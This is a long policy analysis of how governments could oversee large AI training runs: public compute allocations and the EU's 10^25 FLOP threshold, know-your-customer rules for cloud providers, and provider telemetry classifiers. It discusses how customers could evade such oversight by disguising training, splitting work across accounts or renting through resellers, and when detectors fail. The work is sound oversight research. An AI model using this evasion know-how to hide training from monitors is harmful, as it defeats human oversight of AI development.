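| AI Factories (EU) | 19 centers, the most powerful with about 24,000 H100-equivalents | About 4.6 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 | Evaluation above 50,000 GPU-hours |
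| Gigafactories (EU, planned) | Up to seven, each with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents when complete | None yet | EU AI Act, screening of all end users |

Of the conditions in the last column, only the EU AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, and it is a general law, not a rule of the gigafactory program. None of the programs' own conditions adds a duty when a project crosses 10^25 FLOP. Some of the rules could even put developers under some pressure to release a publicly funded model that turned out to be dangerous. NAIRR expects teams to make all their results and products as public as possible, and *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows free computing time for projects that build open "frontier" models, which must then be widely available. Governments wrote these rules so that taxpayers would benefit from what they paid for.

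### The largest award in FLOP

The 3 million node-hours in the table went to AuroraGPT, an effort led by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory to build general-purpose models for science. The award is 50% larger than the upper end of INCITE's usual range and almost four times the 770,000 Aurora node-hours that Argonne listed for the project in 2025.

Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs, so 3 million node-hours are 18 million GPU-hours. Intel rates the chip at a peak of about 840 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, the same assumption as for the H100, the award is worth

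18 million × 3,600 seconds × 840 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about twice the EU's threshold. The result depends heavily on utilization, which may well be lower on Aurora because Intel's peak figure assumes a clock speed that the chips may not sustain under load. The award would still provide 10^25 FLOP at any utilization above about 18%. It could not provide 10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic, because even at full speed it would reach only 5.4 × 10^25.

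A single training run would need nearly half of the award to cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and AuroraGPT also plans to use the award to train models of various sizes, from 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, evaluate them, and train them further to follow instructions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters would pass the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens. The whole award is enough for about 9 trillion. A publicly allocated run above the threshold is therefore possible in 2026, but the published award does not establish that one has taken place. Argonne's staff could find out by checking the scheduler log and asking the project a few questions.

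Europe's existing machines come close to the threshold too. The grants website Granted AI reproduces EuroHPC JU's rules for the GPU section of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona that uses H100s. A project can request up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours, but only 339,000 are available each month. At that rate, using the full request would take nearly 14 months, although the rules describe a 12-month project. In 12 months, a project could use about 4.1 million GPU-hours, or 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little over half of the EU threshold.

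### Is this a good way to monitor training?

The strength of public allocation is that selecting projects already involves most of the oversight. A program that has to choose 75 projects out of 143 needs to know who the applicants are, what they plan to do and whether they can do it. If a government also wanted to ask AI projects about dangerous capabilities, it could add a section to the application form, which reviewers already read. It could also require testing for awards above some number of node-hours, and withhold the next year's time from a project that had not done it. To require the same of a private developer, it would probably need a new law.

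Public programs are small, though. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful supercomputer among the AI Factories, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, enough to do all the computing in AuroraGPT's award in under nine hours. The developers whose models worry governments most do not need to apply to a public program. Close oversight of public compute therefore covers mostly academic scientists and small companies, and those with enough money could rent chips instead if they found the questions too intrusive.

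Reviewers also look for good science, not danger. INCITE's criteria cover the merit of the research, the team, the plan and the readiness of the software, but not what someone could do with the finished model. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) names ethical AI as a focus, but that leaves a great deal to the individual reviewer. A panel of chemists might well approve an excellent proposal for a model that designs toxic molecules, because its potential impact is high. Adding a risk criterion would help only if the panel included people able to apply it. It seems to me that programs could close this gap at fairly low cost, since so few of their projects train large models.

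Allocation also gives officials a say in who can build models. International panels rank INCITE's proposals, but managers of the computing centers make the final selection. One of the largest awards went to a project that is led from the laboratory hosting the machine and serves the Department of Energy's plans for AI in science. That is a legitimate use of a government's computers, and nothing suggests that the panels were overruled. Still, if a government used allocation to control who could train large models, its rivals and critics would have good reason to distrust its choices.

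The argument over who should win has been more open in Europe. In March 2026, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) urged EuroHPC JU to exclude any gigafactory consortium in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant position. The association presented this as a matter of sovereignty, but its members might also gain from having fewer competitors.

The application process may keep some developers away. A group that applied to INCITE in June 2026 will hear in November and start computing in 2027, whereas a customer with a credit card can get a block of 512 H100s from AWS within half an hour if the chips are available. Companies that want to keep their results private must pay the full cost and go through the same peer review and reporting as other applicants. They may not put proprietary information in the proposal, so they must persuade reviewers without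 explaining exactly what is new about their model. INCITE received 143 proposals, so many researchers appear to accept these terms, but the number of companies put off by them is unknown.

### Gigafactories and their private customers

The EU's planned AI gigafactories would remove the objection about scale. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) covers four medium-size facilities and three large ones. Medium-size facilities would open with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and large ones with at least 40,000. These minimums would later rise to 75,000 and 100,000 if the EU's next long-term budget provides the money. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

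At their final minimum size, the seven facilities would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as SpaceXAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Applications for the large facilities are due by December 3, 2026. EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline for the others to February 4, 2027, to give national governments time to commit their share. The winners should start operating within 18 months of selection.

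Unlike Aurora, these will be mainly commercial sites. EuroHPC JU estimates that each will cost at least €4–5 billion. The EU will pay for at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or buy computing time worth the same amount, and member states must at least match it. Computing time is shared in proportion to funding, so if the states only match the EU's maximum, the public side will control about a third of the capacity and industrial partners will sell the rest.

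Public oversight will therefore be uneven. For the EU's own share, the operator must submit an audit report and usage data every January, and EuroHPC JU will decide who gets access. The regulation requires no such audit for commercial customers. Large customers such as American cloud companies may run their part of the facility largely as they like and sell services from it to their own customers.

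EuroHPC JU still has some control over that part. The operator must screen end users across the entire facility, including customers of a cloud company that leases a section of it. A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the countries that paid, will regularly review what types of users the site serves and how well the screening works. It must also approve access agreements with organizations outside the EU that raise security concerns. On paper, these rules give public authorities more information than a government has about a typical private data center.

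The screening covers who the users are and whether they threaten the EU's interests, so the governance body will not learn from it how much compute a customer has spent on one model. A European company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on commercially purchased time would pass the screening easily, and the audit of the EU's share would not include its run. The operator would have the usage data because it runs the machines, and the rules require it to keep telemetry (routine readings such as power draw) and other operational data inside the EU and under the law of a member state. A European regulator could then demand the data under ordinary law, but an American regulator would find this difficult because EuroHPC JU wants these sites protected from foreign legal demands.

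Extending the yearly audit to all computing time above some number of chip-hours per customer would be a cheap improvement. Cloud companies would probably object, and EuroHPC JU may not want to insist, since the gigafactories depend on private investors for most of their funding.

India relies more on private supply. Its IndiaAI scheme subsidizes time on chips that private providers own, so the government receives the application while the provider keeps the machine's logs. An overseer can compare a run's stated purpose with how the chips were actually used only if the subsidy agreement requires the provider to share those logs.

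## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

Customers who rent chips from a cloud company mostly have to show that they can pay, while people who apply for time on a public supercomputer have to explain who they are and what they want to compute. When the US Commerce Department asked for comments on customer identity checks in 2021, respondents said that American providers normally required an email address and a payment method before opening an account but otherwise had no common practice, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

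Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who a client is, find out who owns the client and report suspicious activity. Researchers and at least one large cloud provider, Microsoft, have proposed similar rules for compute providers.

### Bank-style checks for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives a detailed proposal for identity checks on customers who rent compute. Egan and Heim prefer controlling rented compute to controlling chip sales because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

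The checks would start at a compute threshold that the government would set with industry and review regularly. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a customer would reach that threshold after about 15 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. American and foreign developers would go through the same checks.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25% of it), the provider would also record dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The provider would check these details against official registries. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for and whether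 the customer planned to sublet any of it.

Customers could probably supply the documents easily, since their banks ask for the same ones. A customer's stated purpose is harder to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data, so Egan and Heim would rely on what the provider already knows from the order, such as the type of cluster and the number of chip-hours.

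Most large customers would complete the checks when they signed a contract. For the others, the provider would track their total chip-hours and set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. A customer using 10,000 H100s would have about 12 days after the second alert to finish the paperwork.

The provider would keep customers' identity records and report to the US government only those who matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs of high risk include being on a US sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear sources of funding, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Under these criteria, the provider would keep records on a well-known developer but would not report its training runs of ordinary frontier size. Officials would have to broaden the profile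 to receive reports of every such run.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because only a handful of models had used that much compute. But a customer's chip-hours also include time spent answering users' questions. A company that ran 1,700 H100s around the clock for a year would use about 15 million chip-hours even if it trained nothing. The provider would therefore have to check many customers who are not developing large models, or find a way to distinguish them from those who are.

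They also assumed that anyone buying this much compute would have to negotiate with a sales team, which would investigate the customer to make sure it could pay. That was a fair description in 2023. By 2026 an organization could reserve enough B300 chips at AWS, without dealing with a salesperson, to match the compute used to train GPT-4 in about 16 weeks. Because customers pay for these reservations in advance, AWS also has less commercial reason to investigate them. Formal checks would probably add the most for customers of this size, since nobody at the provider may have met them.

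### What happened when banks did it

US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim conclude that compute regulators should be willing to impose serious penalties early. The episode is good evidence that identity checks need enforcement, and some evidence that companies respond quickly when rules are enforced.

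Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A public compute threshold gives customers a similar incentive to split their work across accounts. Egan and Heim propose making each provider responsible for noticing when several accounts belong to the same customer. Detecting this across providers would be harder, because antitrust law limits how freely competitors can share customer information.

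Other bank clients hid behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule due to start in January 2024 would help by requiring companies registered in the United States to disclose who controls them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud providers cannot rely on those disclosures to identify the owners of American shell companies.

Egan and Heim's full checks would apply only to customers with compute bills in the tens of millions of dollars. Even if there were several hundred of these customers, a provider could afford to examine each one, and officials could do their own spot checks. The usual argument against copying banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks is their cost. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide, but banks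 have to check ordinary account holders.

Cloud providers see less of the activity being monitored than banks do. Bank regulators care about the movement of money, and a bank can see the amount and destination of every transfer. A cloud provider can see who pays and how many chips are running, but a monitor would need other evidence to learn whether the customer was training a model.

### The rule that Commerce proposed

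Egan and Heim advised the government to build on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all cloud customers under this order and full checks for those above the compute threshold.

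President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later added duties concerning resellers and AI training, and in January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one rule to carry out both orders. Unlike Egan and Heim's plan, which selects customers by how much compute they use, the rule selects them by nationality.

The rule would cover "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run their own software. That includes free trials and small virtual servers as well as clusters of AI chips. Each American provider would need a written customer identification program to determine whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the provider would have no further duties for that account.

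If the customer or an owner was foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses the customer logged in from. It would then verify identities, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not do so, it would follow its written rules for refusing, restricting or closing the account. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its program to Commerce every year.

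The bureau defined beneficial owners using the same 25% ownership test as Egan and Heim. Nobody would meet that test in a company whose shareholders each own less than 25%, so the definition also includes anyone with "substantial control". Commerce asked the public what that phrase should mean.

#### American customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are American companies, so the government would learn little or nothing from the rule about training by the developers with some of the largest computing fleets. Executive Order 14110 covered them through a separate reporting requirement for developers, which ended when Trump revoked the order.

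Once officials know there is something to ask about, the US government can question an American company directly and needs a provider's help mainly with customers abroad. But the provider's records might be the only early sign of an unknown American start-up renting a large cluster, and the proposed rule would not make the provider collect or report them. Egan and Heim's approach handles this case better.

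#### Privacy

Several commenters asked Commerce to make the rule consistent with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but it did not address each item. The login records look hardest to defend, because providers would log the date and time of each access, and over months these logs could show where and when a customer's staff worked.

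Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would have to protect it and limit which employees could see it. The annual certificates would mainly contain procedures and counts, such as the number of unverified foreign accounts. Police and other investigators would still need to request an individual customer's file. For large AI training runs, however, the provider would have to send the customer's details to Commerce without being asked. Commerce left out national identification numbers, which Egan and Heim would collect, because it considered collecting them too burdensome.

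#### Reports on training runs

A provider would have to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws. Knowledge includes being aware that such a transaction is highly likely, and the Commerce Department could infer knowledge if a provider deliberately avoided the facts.

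Each report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give its expected start and end dates and the type of AI chip used. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights (its parameters) and list any unauthorized access to weights or source code in the past four years. A monitor would then know whose training run to look for, when to look and how much compute to expect.

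The Bureau of Industry and Security would require a report from an American company that invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits, if the company had reason to believe the developer would spend them on such a model. A provider would also have to report a training run that did not meet the definition at first but later did.

The provider had to file the report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. If a customer signed a contract well in advance, Commerce could learn of the run before it began. If training started on the day of signing, the report could arrive a sixth of the way through a 90-day run. A customer with as many chips as SpaceXAI could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP before the report was due.

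The proposal gave no numerical definition of "large." Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately, possibly including a compute threshold, and to update them as the technology changed. Separate publication would have made the threshold easier to keep current, but providers could not tell from the proposal alone which customers they would have to report.

The penalties were much larger than the one that changed banks' behavior in 1985. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s rented at $2 per chip-hour, the maximum penalty would be about $280 million.

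#### Customers who might go elsewhere

Commerce would also gain the power to ban or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries from which many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks. Commenters warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries.

Someone who rents a few servers could easily avoid identity checks by switching to a foreign provider. A customer who needs 30,000 recent AI chips has far fewer choices, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Egan and Heim are more worried about the long term, when customers who value privacy might gradually move to countries with lighter rules and American providers might lose their lead. They want the United States to agree on common standards with Europe and Japan, and to keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve.

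Banking offers a precedent. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set common standards for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It calls for extra checks on clients from countries that fail to apply those standards, which makes it harder for clients to avoid checks by changing countries. The task force was founded 17 years after American banks' reporting duties began, so a country that starts checking compute customers alone may have to wait a long time for others to follow.

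#### Small providers

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 providers, and the high estimate also counts all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not rent out computing. At the high end, the average cost would be about $93,000 per company, which is a lot for a small business. Commerce expected companies to spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and setting up a program, and 91 hours a year updating and certifying the program.

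The Bureau of Industry and Security refused to exempt small companies because attackers could use an unregulated company to reach the wider network. Instead, it would let resellers adopt the identification program of the provider they bought from. Any provider could also apply for an exemption if it had a good enough program for deterring abuse, but exempt providers would still have to report training runs.

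The bureau's argument is convincing for hackers who need only a few servers, but much weaker for AI training. A provider with 300 H100s would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations, so checking its customers would give a monitor almost no information about large training runs. If training were the only concern, a size threshold like Egan and Heim's would spare small providers the expense of these checks.

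Commerce estimated the government's own cost at only $409,200, for two employees to spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications. At the stated wage of $102.30 an hour, that work should cost about $1 million. Either amount is less than half a percent of the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allocated to FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces bank KYC. Such light supervision would probably not have been enough, given how little banks did before 1985.

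### Resellers

When customers rent computing power through a reseller, the provider's records may identify only the reseller. If a reseller's account uses 4,000 chips for three months, the provider knows the reseller's name and the number of chips, but may not know who used them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign resellers might not keep track of their customers' identities. Investigators with a court order for the American provider's records would then learn only which reseller was involved.

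When a company rents computing power through a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, so a check on the customer's beneficial owners identifies the people who own the reseller. The provider could have a complete and accurate file on those people without knowing anything about the company training a model on its chips.

The proposed rule would treat American resellers as providers, with the same duties to identify customers. Commerce has less power over foreign resellers, so it would regulate them through their American providers. A provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller's identification program met the same basic standards. The provider would certify that program to Commerce every year and hand over a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller had failed to carry out its program and had not fixed the problem, it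 would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A foreign reseller would also have 15 days to tell the provider about any large training run covered by the rule. The provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, by which time a 90-day run could be a third complete.

This would fix the gap in identity checks only to the extent that resellers were honest. The provider would receive the reseller's written procedures, not its customer files, so it might not notice if the reseller ignored those procedures. It would also have a reason not to look, because it would lose a paying customer if it found a violation. The penalties for deliberately avoiding the facts would help, as would independent audits. Commerce asked for comments on whether to require audits of providers' own programs, but did not propose a general requirement.

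Longer resale chains would make users even harder to identify. The bureau's explanation describes a foreign reseller as a company with an account at an American provider. If that reseller's customer resold the compute, it is unclear who would have to identify the final user. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant, but this would also depend on honest answers from the first customer.

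Nobody outside the industry seems to know how common these reseller chains are. Commerce could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat it as a business secret. It assumed that about half of American providers had at least one. The annual certificates, which had to list each provider's foreign resellers, would have given the government a first count.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

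Comments on the proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The repeal of Executive Order 14110 then removed the instructions behind two of its main parts:

| Proposed duty | Order behind it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreign customers and owners, keep records | 13984 (Trump, 2021) | Order not affected by the repeal, rule not final |
| Ban or restrict certain foreign accounts | 13984 | Order not affected by the repeal, rule not final |
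| Make foreign resellers identify their customers | 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order repealed |
| Report foreign customers' large training runs | 14110 | Order repealed |

Commerce could still finish the first half of the rule, on identity checks. It might also be able to keep some duties for resellers, because Executive Order 13984 covers any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", which could describe a reseller's customer. That order doesn't provide similar support for requiring reports on training runs, which would probably need a new order or an act of Congress.

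The Commerce Department has since turned to export controls. Under its November 2026 rule, it expects chip exporters to keep records of the checks foreign data centers run on their customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But the aim is to find customers with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

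For most other customers, identity checks are largely up to the provider. Microsoft has publicly supported KYC for advanced AI. Egan and Heim thought providers might already make similar checks on large customers to be sure of getting paid, and that they probably looked for people using several accounts to get around their terms of service. Both seem plausible, particularly for contracts as large as Anthropic's. But providers design these checks to protect their own business, and a company that pays on time may pass them without explaining who owns it or whether it is renting the chips for someone else.

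## What a cloud provider can measure about a customer's training run

A cloud provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer's chips are computing. It does have other useful information, because it has to bill for the chips and keep them running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that governments should use this information to check on AI developers, and proposes four roles for providers.

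As a securer, the cloud provider protects customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used which chips and when. As a verifier, it checks facts such as whether a customer is training a model and how much compute the model has used. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules. Airlines do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

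Providers already keep usage records for billing and can shut off any account. Heim and colleagues think that good providers protect their customers well enough against opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that the current system for reporting and fixing flaws in cloud software does not meet the security needs of AI. Weak security would also affect monitoring, because detailed records of every large training run would be valuable to spies.

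A law could also prevent violations by forbidding providers to supply compute above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. In the United States, this would probably need new legislation. It would also need reliable verification, because a provider that cuts off an innocent customer loses revenue and may face a lawsuit.

### The records a provider already has

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small. They found that providers often collect technical readings from their servers and networks to improve their service. The table lists the main kinds of record and what a monitor could learn from each.

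| Record | Type of work | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and the network linking them | Tens of thousands of closely linked chips suggest large-scale training | Peak speed |
| Hours of use | Weeks of continuous use fit a long training run | Upper limit on operations |
| Traffic between servers | Regular exchanges suggest one job spread across many servers | Which servers worked together |
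| Traffic to the outside | Training needs little, a public chatbot needs much more | Whether machines elsewhere took part |
| Power draw | Changes over time may separate training from answering users | Rough estimate of operations |
| Chip and memory utilization | Steady in training, usually variable when a model answers users | Closer estimate of operations |
| Operations by number format | Low precision separates AI from most scientific computing | Nearly a direct count |

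Every provider knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it bills for that use. Some also record power, network traffic and chip utilization. Counting a customer's operations by number format would be unusual.

Billing records are the hardest data for a customer to falsify, because they come from the provider's own systems and a customer cannot use chips it has not ordered. A customer could change its power or traffic patterns, but this would make its computing less efficient. A monitor should therefore rely on billing records for the amount of compute and use technical readings, such as power and traffic, mainly to identify the kind of job.

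Providers do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings, and normally cannot inspect them because of how they design their services. They therefore cannot tell from their records whether a model was trained on dangerous biological data.

### Counting chip-hours toward a threshold

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed. The simplest method assumes the chips ran at full speed the whole time, so it gives an upper limit. For 32,500 H100s over 90 days, the limit is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times what the chips would perform at 40% utilization.

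Technical readings can help a provider estimate how many operations a training run performs, but some are less helpful than their names suggest. Nvidia's "GPU utilization" figure is the share of time a chip was busy, and a busy chip may be working far below its peak speed. Power use is a better indicator, although it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. The H100 also has counters that track operations directly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a customer who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

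A provider can count chip-hours and set the early warnings that Egan and Heim suggested, for example at 50% and 80% of a compute threshold. It first has to decide how many chip-hours the threshold represents. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, but only 14 million if the customer somehow ran its chips at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

With 32,500 chips, a customer would use 14 million chip-hours in 18 days and 70 million in 90 days. Alerts based on the lower figure would come on days 9 and 14, and alerts based on the higher one on days 45 and 72. The lower figure gives the monitor more time but covers many more customers, including some that use the chips only to answer users' questions. The provider could use the lower figure to decide whom to ask about their work, and the higher figure to decide who must show that they have met their legal duties before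 they continue.

Providers can also set alerts on the speed of a customer's cluster. Before its repeal, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster a third of that size could reach the order's threshold for training runs, 10^26 operations, in 90 days while staying below the threshold for clusters. But a speed threshold applies from the first day, and it still works if a customer divides a run among accounts or providers to keep the total operations in each one low.

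A provider can learn little from chip-hours about how the customer divided the work. A customer who uses 70 million H100-hours may have trained one model with 10^26 FLOP or a hundred models with 10^24 each. Heim and colleagues suggest asking the customer to declare what it trained and checking the declaration against the provider's data. Network records are the most useful for this check, because the servers working on one model have to exchange data constantly. If a customer claims to have trained a hundred small models, but the records show all 32,500 chips exchanging data for three months, the provider has good reason to question the customer again.

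### Telling training from other work

By 2024, researchers had built classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using technical readings from more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with standard software and few types of hardware. An error rate of 5% could also be too high if a provider had to report the results to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no one had systematically tested how well the classifiers worked when customers tried to disguise their training.

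Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips provide through standard management software: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers had used made jobs take at least 13 times as long, which is too slow for paying customers.

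The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, or running a finished model. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

The classifier was a random forest, which combined the results of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings. It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time and was right in 98.2% of cases. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Accuracy was almost the same with only five seconds of readings.

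Training leaves these traces because it involves more steps than inference. In both, the model processes its input in a "forward pass". In training, the chip then calculates how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text.

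A provider can't identify training just by looking for chips that are working hard, however. In another test, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each piece of data it moved to or from memory. For 101 of the workloads, this ratio fell within the range typical of training. The classifier avoids mistaking most of these for training because it also uses patterns over time, such as regular rises and falls in power.

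The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on any eight of the nine chip models, it was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. A provider could therefore probably use an existing classifier when it installs a new generation of Nvidia chips. The classifier should be trained on more than one chip model, though, because classifiers trained on one consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips.

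#### Disguised training

To find out how the classifier would handle a new trick, Rahman and Tajdari sorted the disguised runs into 20 families, then left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on the families whose designers had no access to the classifier, but the classifier did poorly on some of them, including one that it caught only 59% of the time. It did worst when the designers knew how an earlier version worked, with 87% accuracy on one such family and 43% on the other.

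Once its training data included examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time, but someone must first find each new disguise by other means. The results also show that a provider should protect its classifier as carefully as its customers' models, since anyone who stole it would have a much better chance of fooling it.

The study's results are more encouraging for large runs. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, so there is more to hide. The same should be true of larger clusters, but the largest machines in the study had eight data-center chips, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. A run on tens of thousands of chips uses a kind of network between servers that the researchers didn't test. They also didn't test Google, Amazon, AMD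 or Huawei chips, although Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google and Amazon.

### False alarms

The share of the classifier's flags that are correct depends on its false-positive rate, which was 3.06%, and on how many of the jobs are training runs. In the study, 62% of the runs were training, and 97% of the flags were correct. Training is probably a much smaller share of the jobs at a general-purpose cloud provider, so more of the flags there would be wrong at the same error rates.

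Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs on its AI chips and 100 of them are training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the 100. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303 jobs, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms. If one employee needed a day to check each flag, checking the false alarms would take more than a working year.

The provider can solve most of this problem with its billing records. An H100 customer needs at least 1.4 million chip-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, so the provider can ignore smaller jobs. The table assumes that 500 of the 10,000 jobs used at least 512 chips for a week, and that 50 used at least 1.4 million chip-hours. These figures and the numbers of training jobs are only illustrative.

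| Jobs checked | Number | Training | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| At least 512 chips for a week | 500 | 60 | 59 | 13 | 82% |
| At least 1.4 million chip-hours | 50 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 96% |

Counting only the largest jobs cuts the list from about 400 names to about 21. It also removes 80 training jobs, but none of them could have reached the threshold. With only 50 jobs left, the provider could also ask every customer what it was doing and use the classifier mainly to check the answers.

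Heim and colleagues propose that a provider first list the few hardware setups it sells that could train a frontier model, and build a classifier from labeled jobs on those setups. The provider would then verify the identity of each customer who rents one of them, ask what the customer plans to do, and compare the answer with the classifier's result. Staff would follow up where the result was uncertain. Staff at a public supercomputer can similarly compare a project's plan with the job log.

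Without a size filter, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine out of ten flags to be correct. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can adjust the classifier to flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more training. A regulator looking for a secret training run would probably accept more false alarms than a provider, which would want to avoid annoying its customers.

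It is also uncertain how well the 3.06% would apply to whole jobs, since it was measured on 30-second stretches of readings. A 90-day job contains about 259,000 such stretches. If the classifier made random mistakes at that rate, it would flag nearly 8,000 of them on every chip that was only answering users' questions. The provider could avoid false alarms from random mistakes by flagging a job only if the classifier classified most of it as training, but the mistakes are probably not random. If the classifier mistakes one company's inference for training, it may do so for the whole 90 days, and more readings would not correct the mistake.

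The researchers also report that the classifier was 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads when it had already learned from the same chip models, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.06%. All the disguised runs were training, so only undisguised work could have caused false alarms. Perhaps learning from hundreds of disguised runs makes a classifier more likely to flag ordinary workloads.

The test also did not include inference for many users at once, such as running a chatbot service. Many of the jobs left after the size filter would be of this kind, so a provider would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own largest customers before relying on the classifier.

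### Shared, managed and encrypted machines

How much a provider can measure also depends on the service it sells. Cloud companies often use software to split one physical server into several virtual ones that different customers can rent. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that this hides low-level readings and makes it hard to tell which customer used the compute. This is a minor problem for large training runs because their developers normally rent whole servers.

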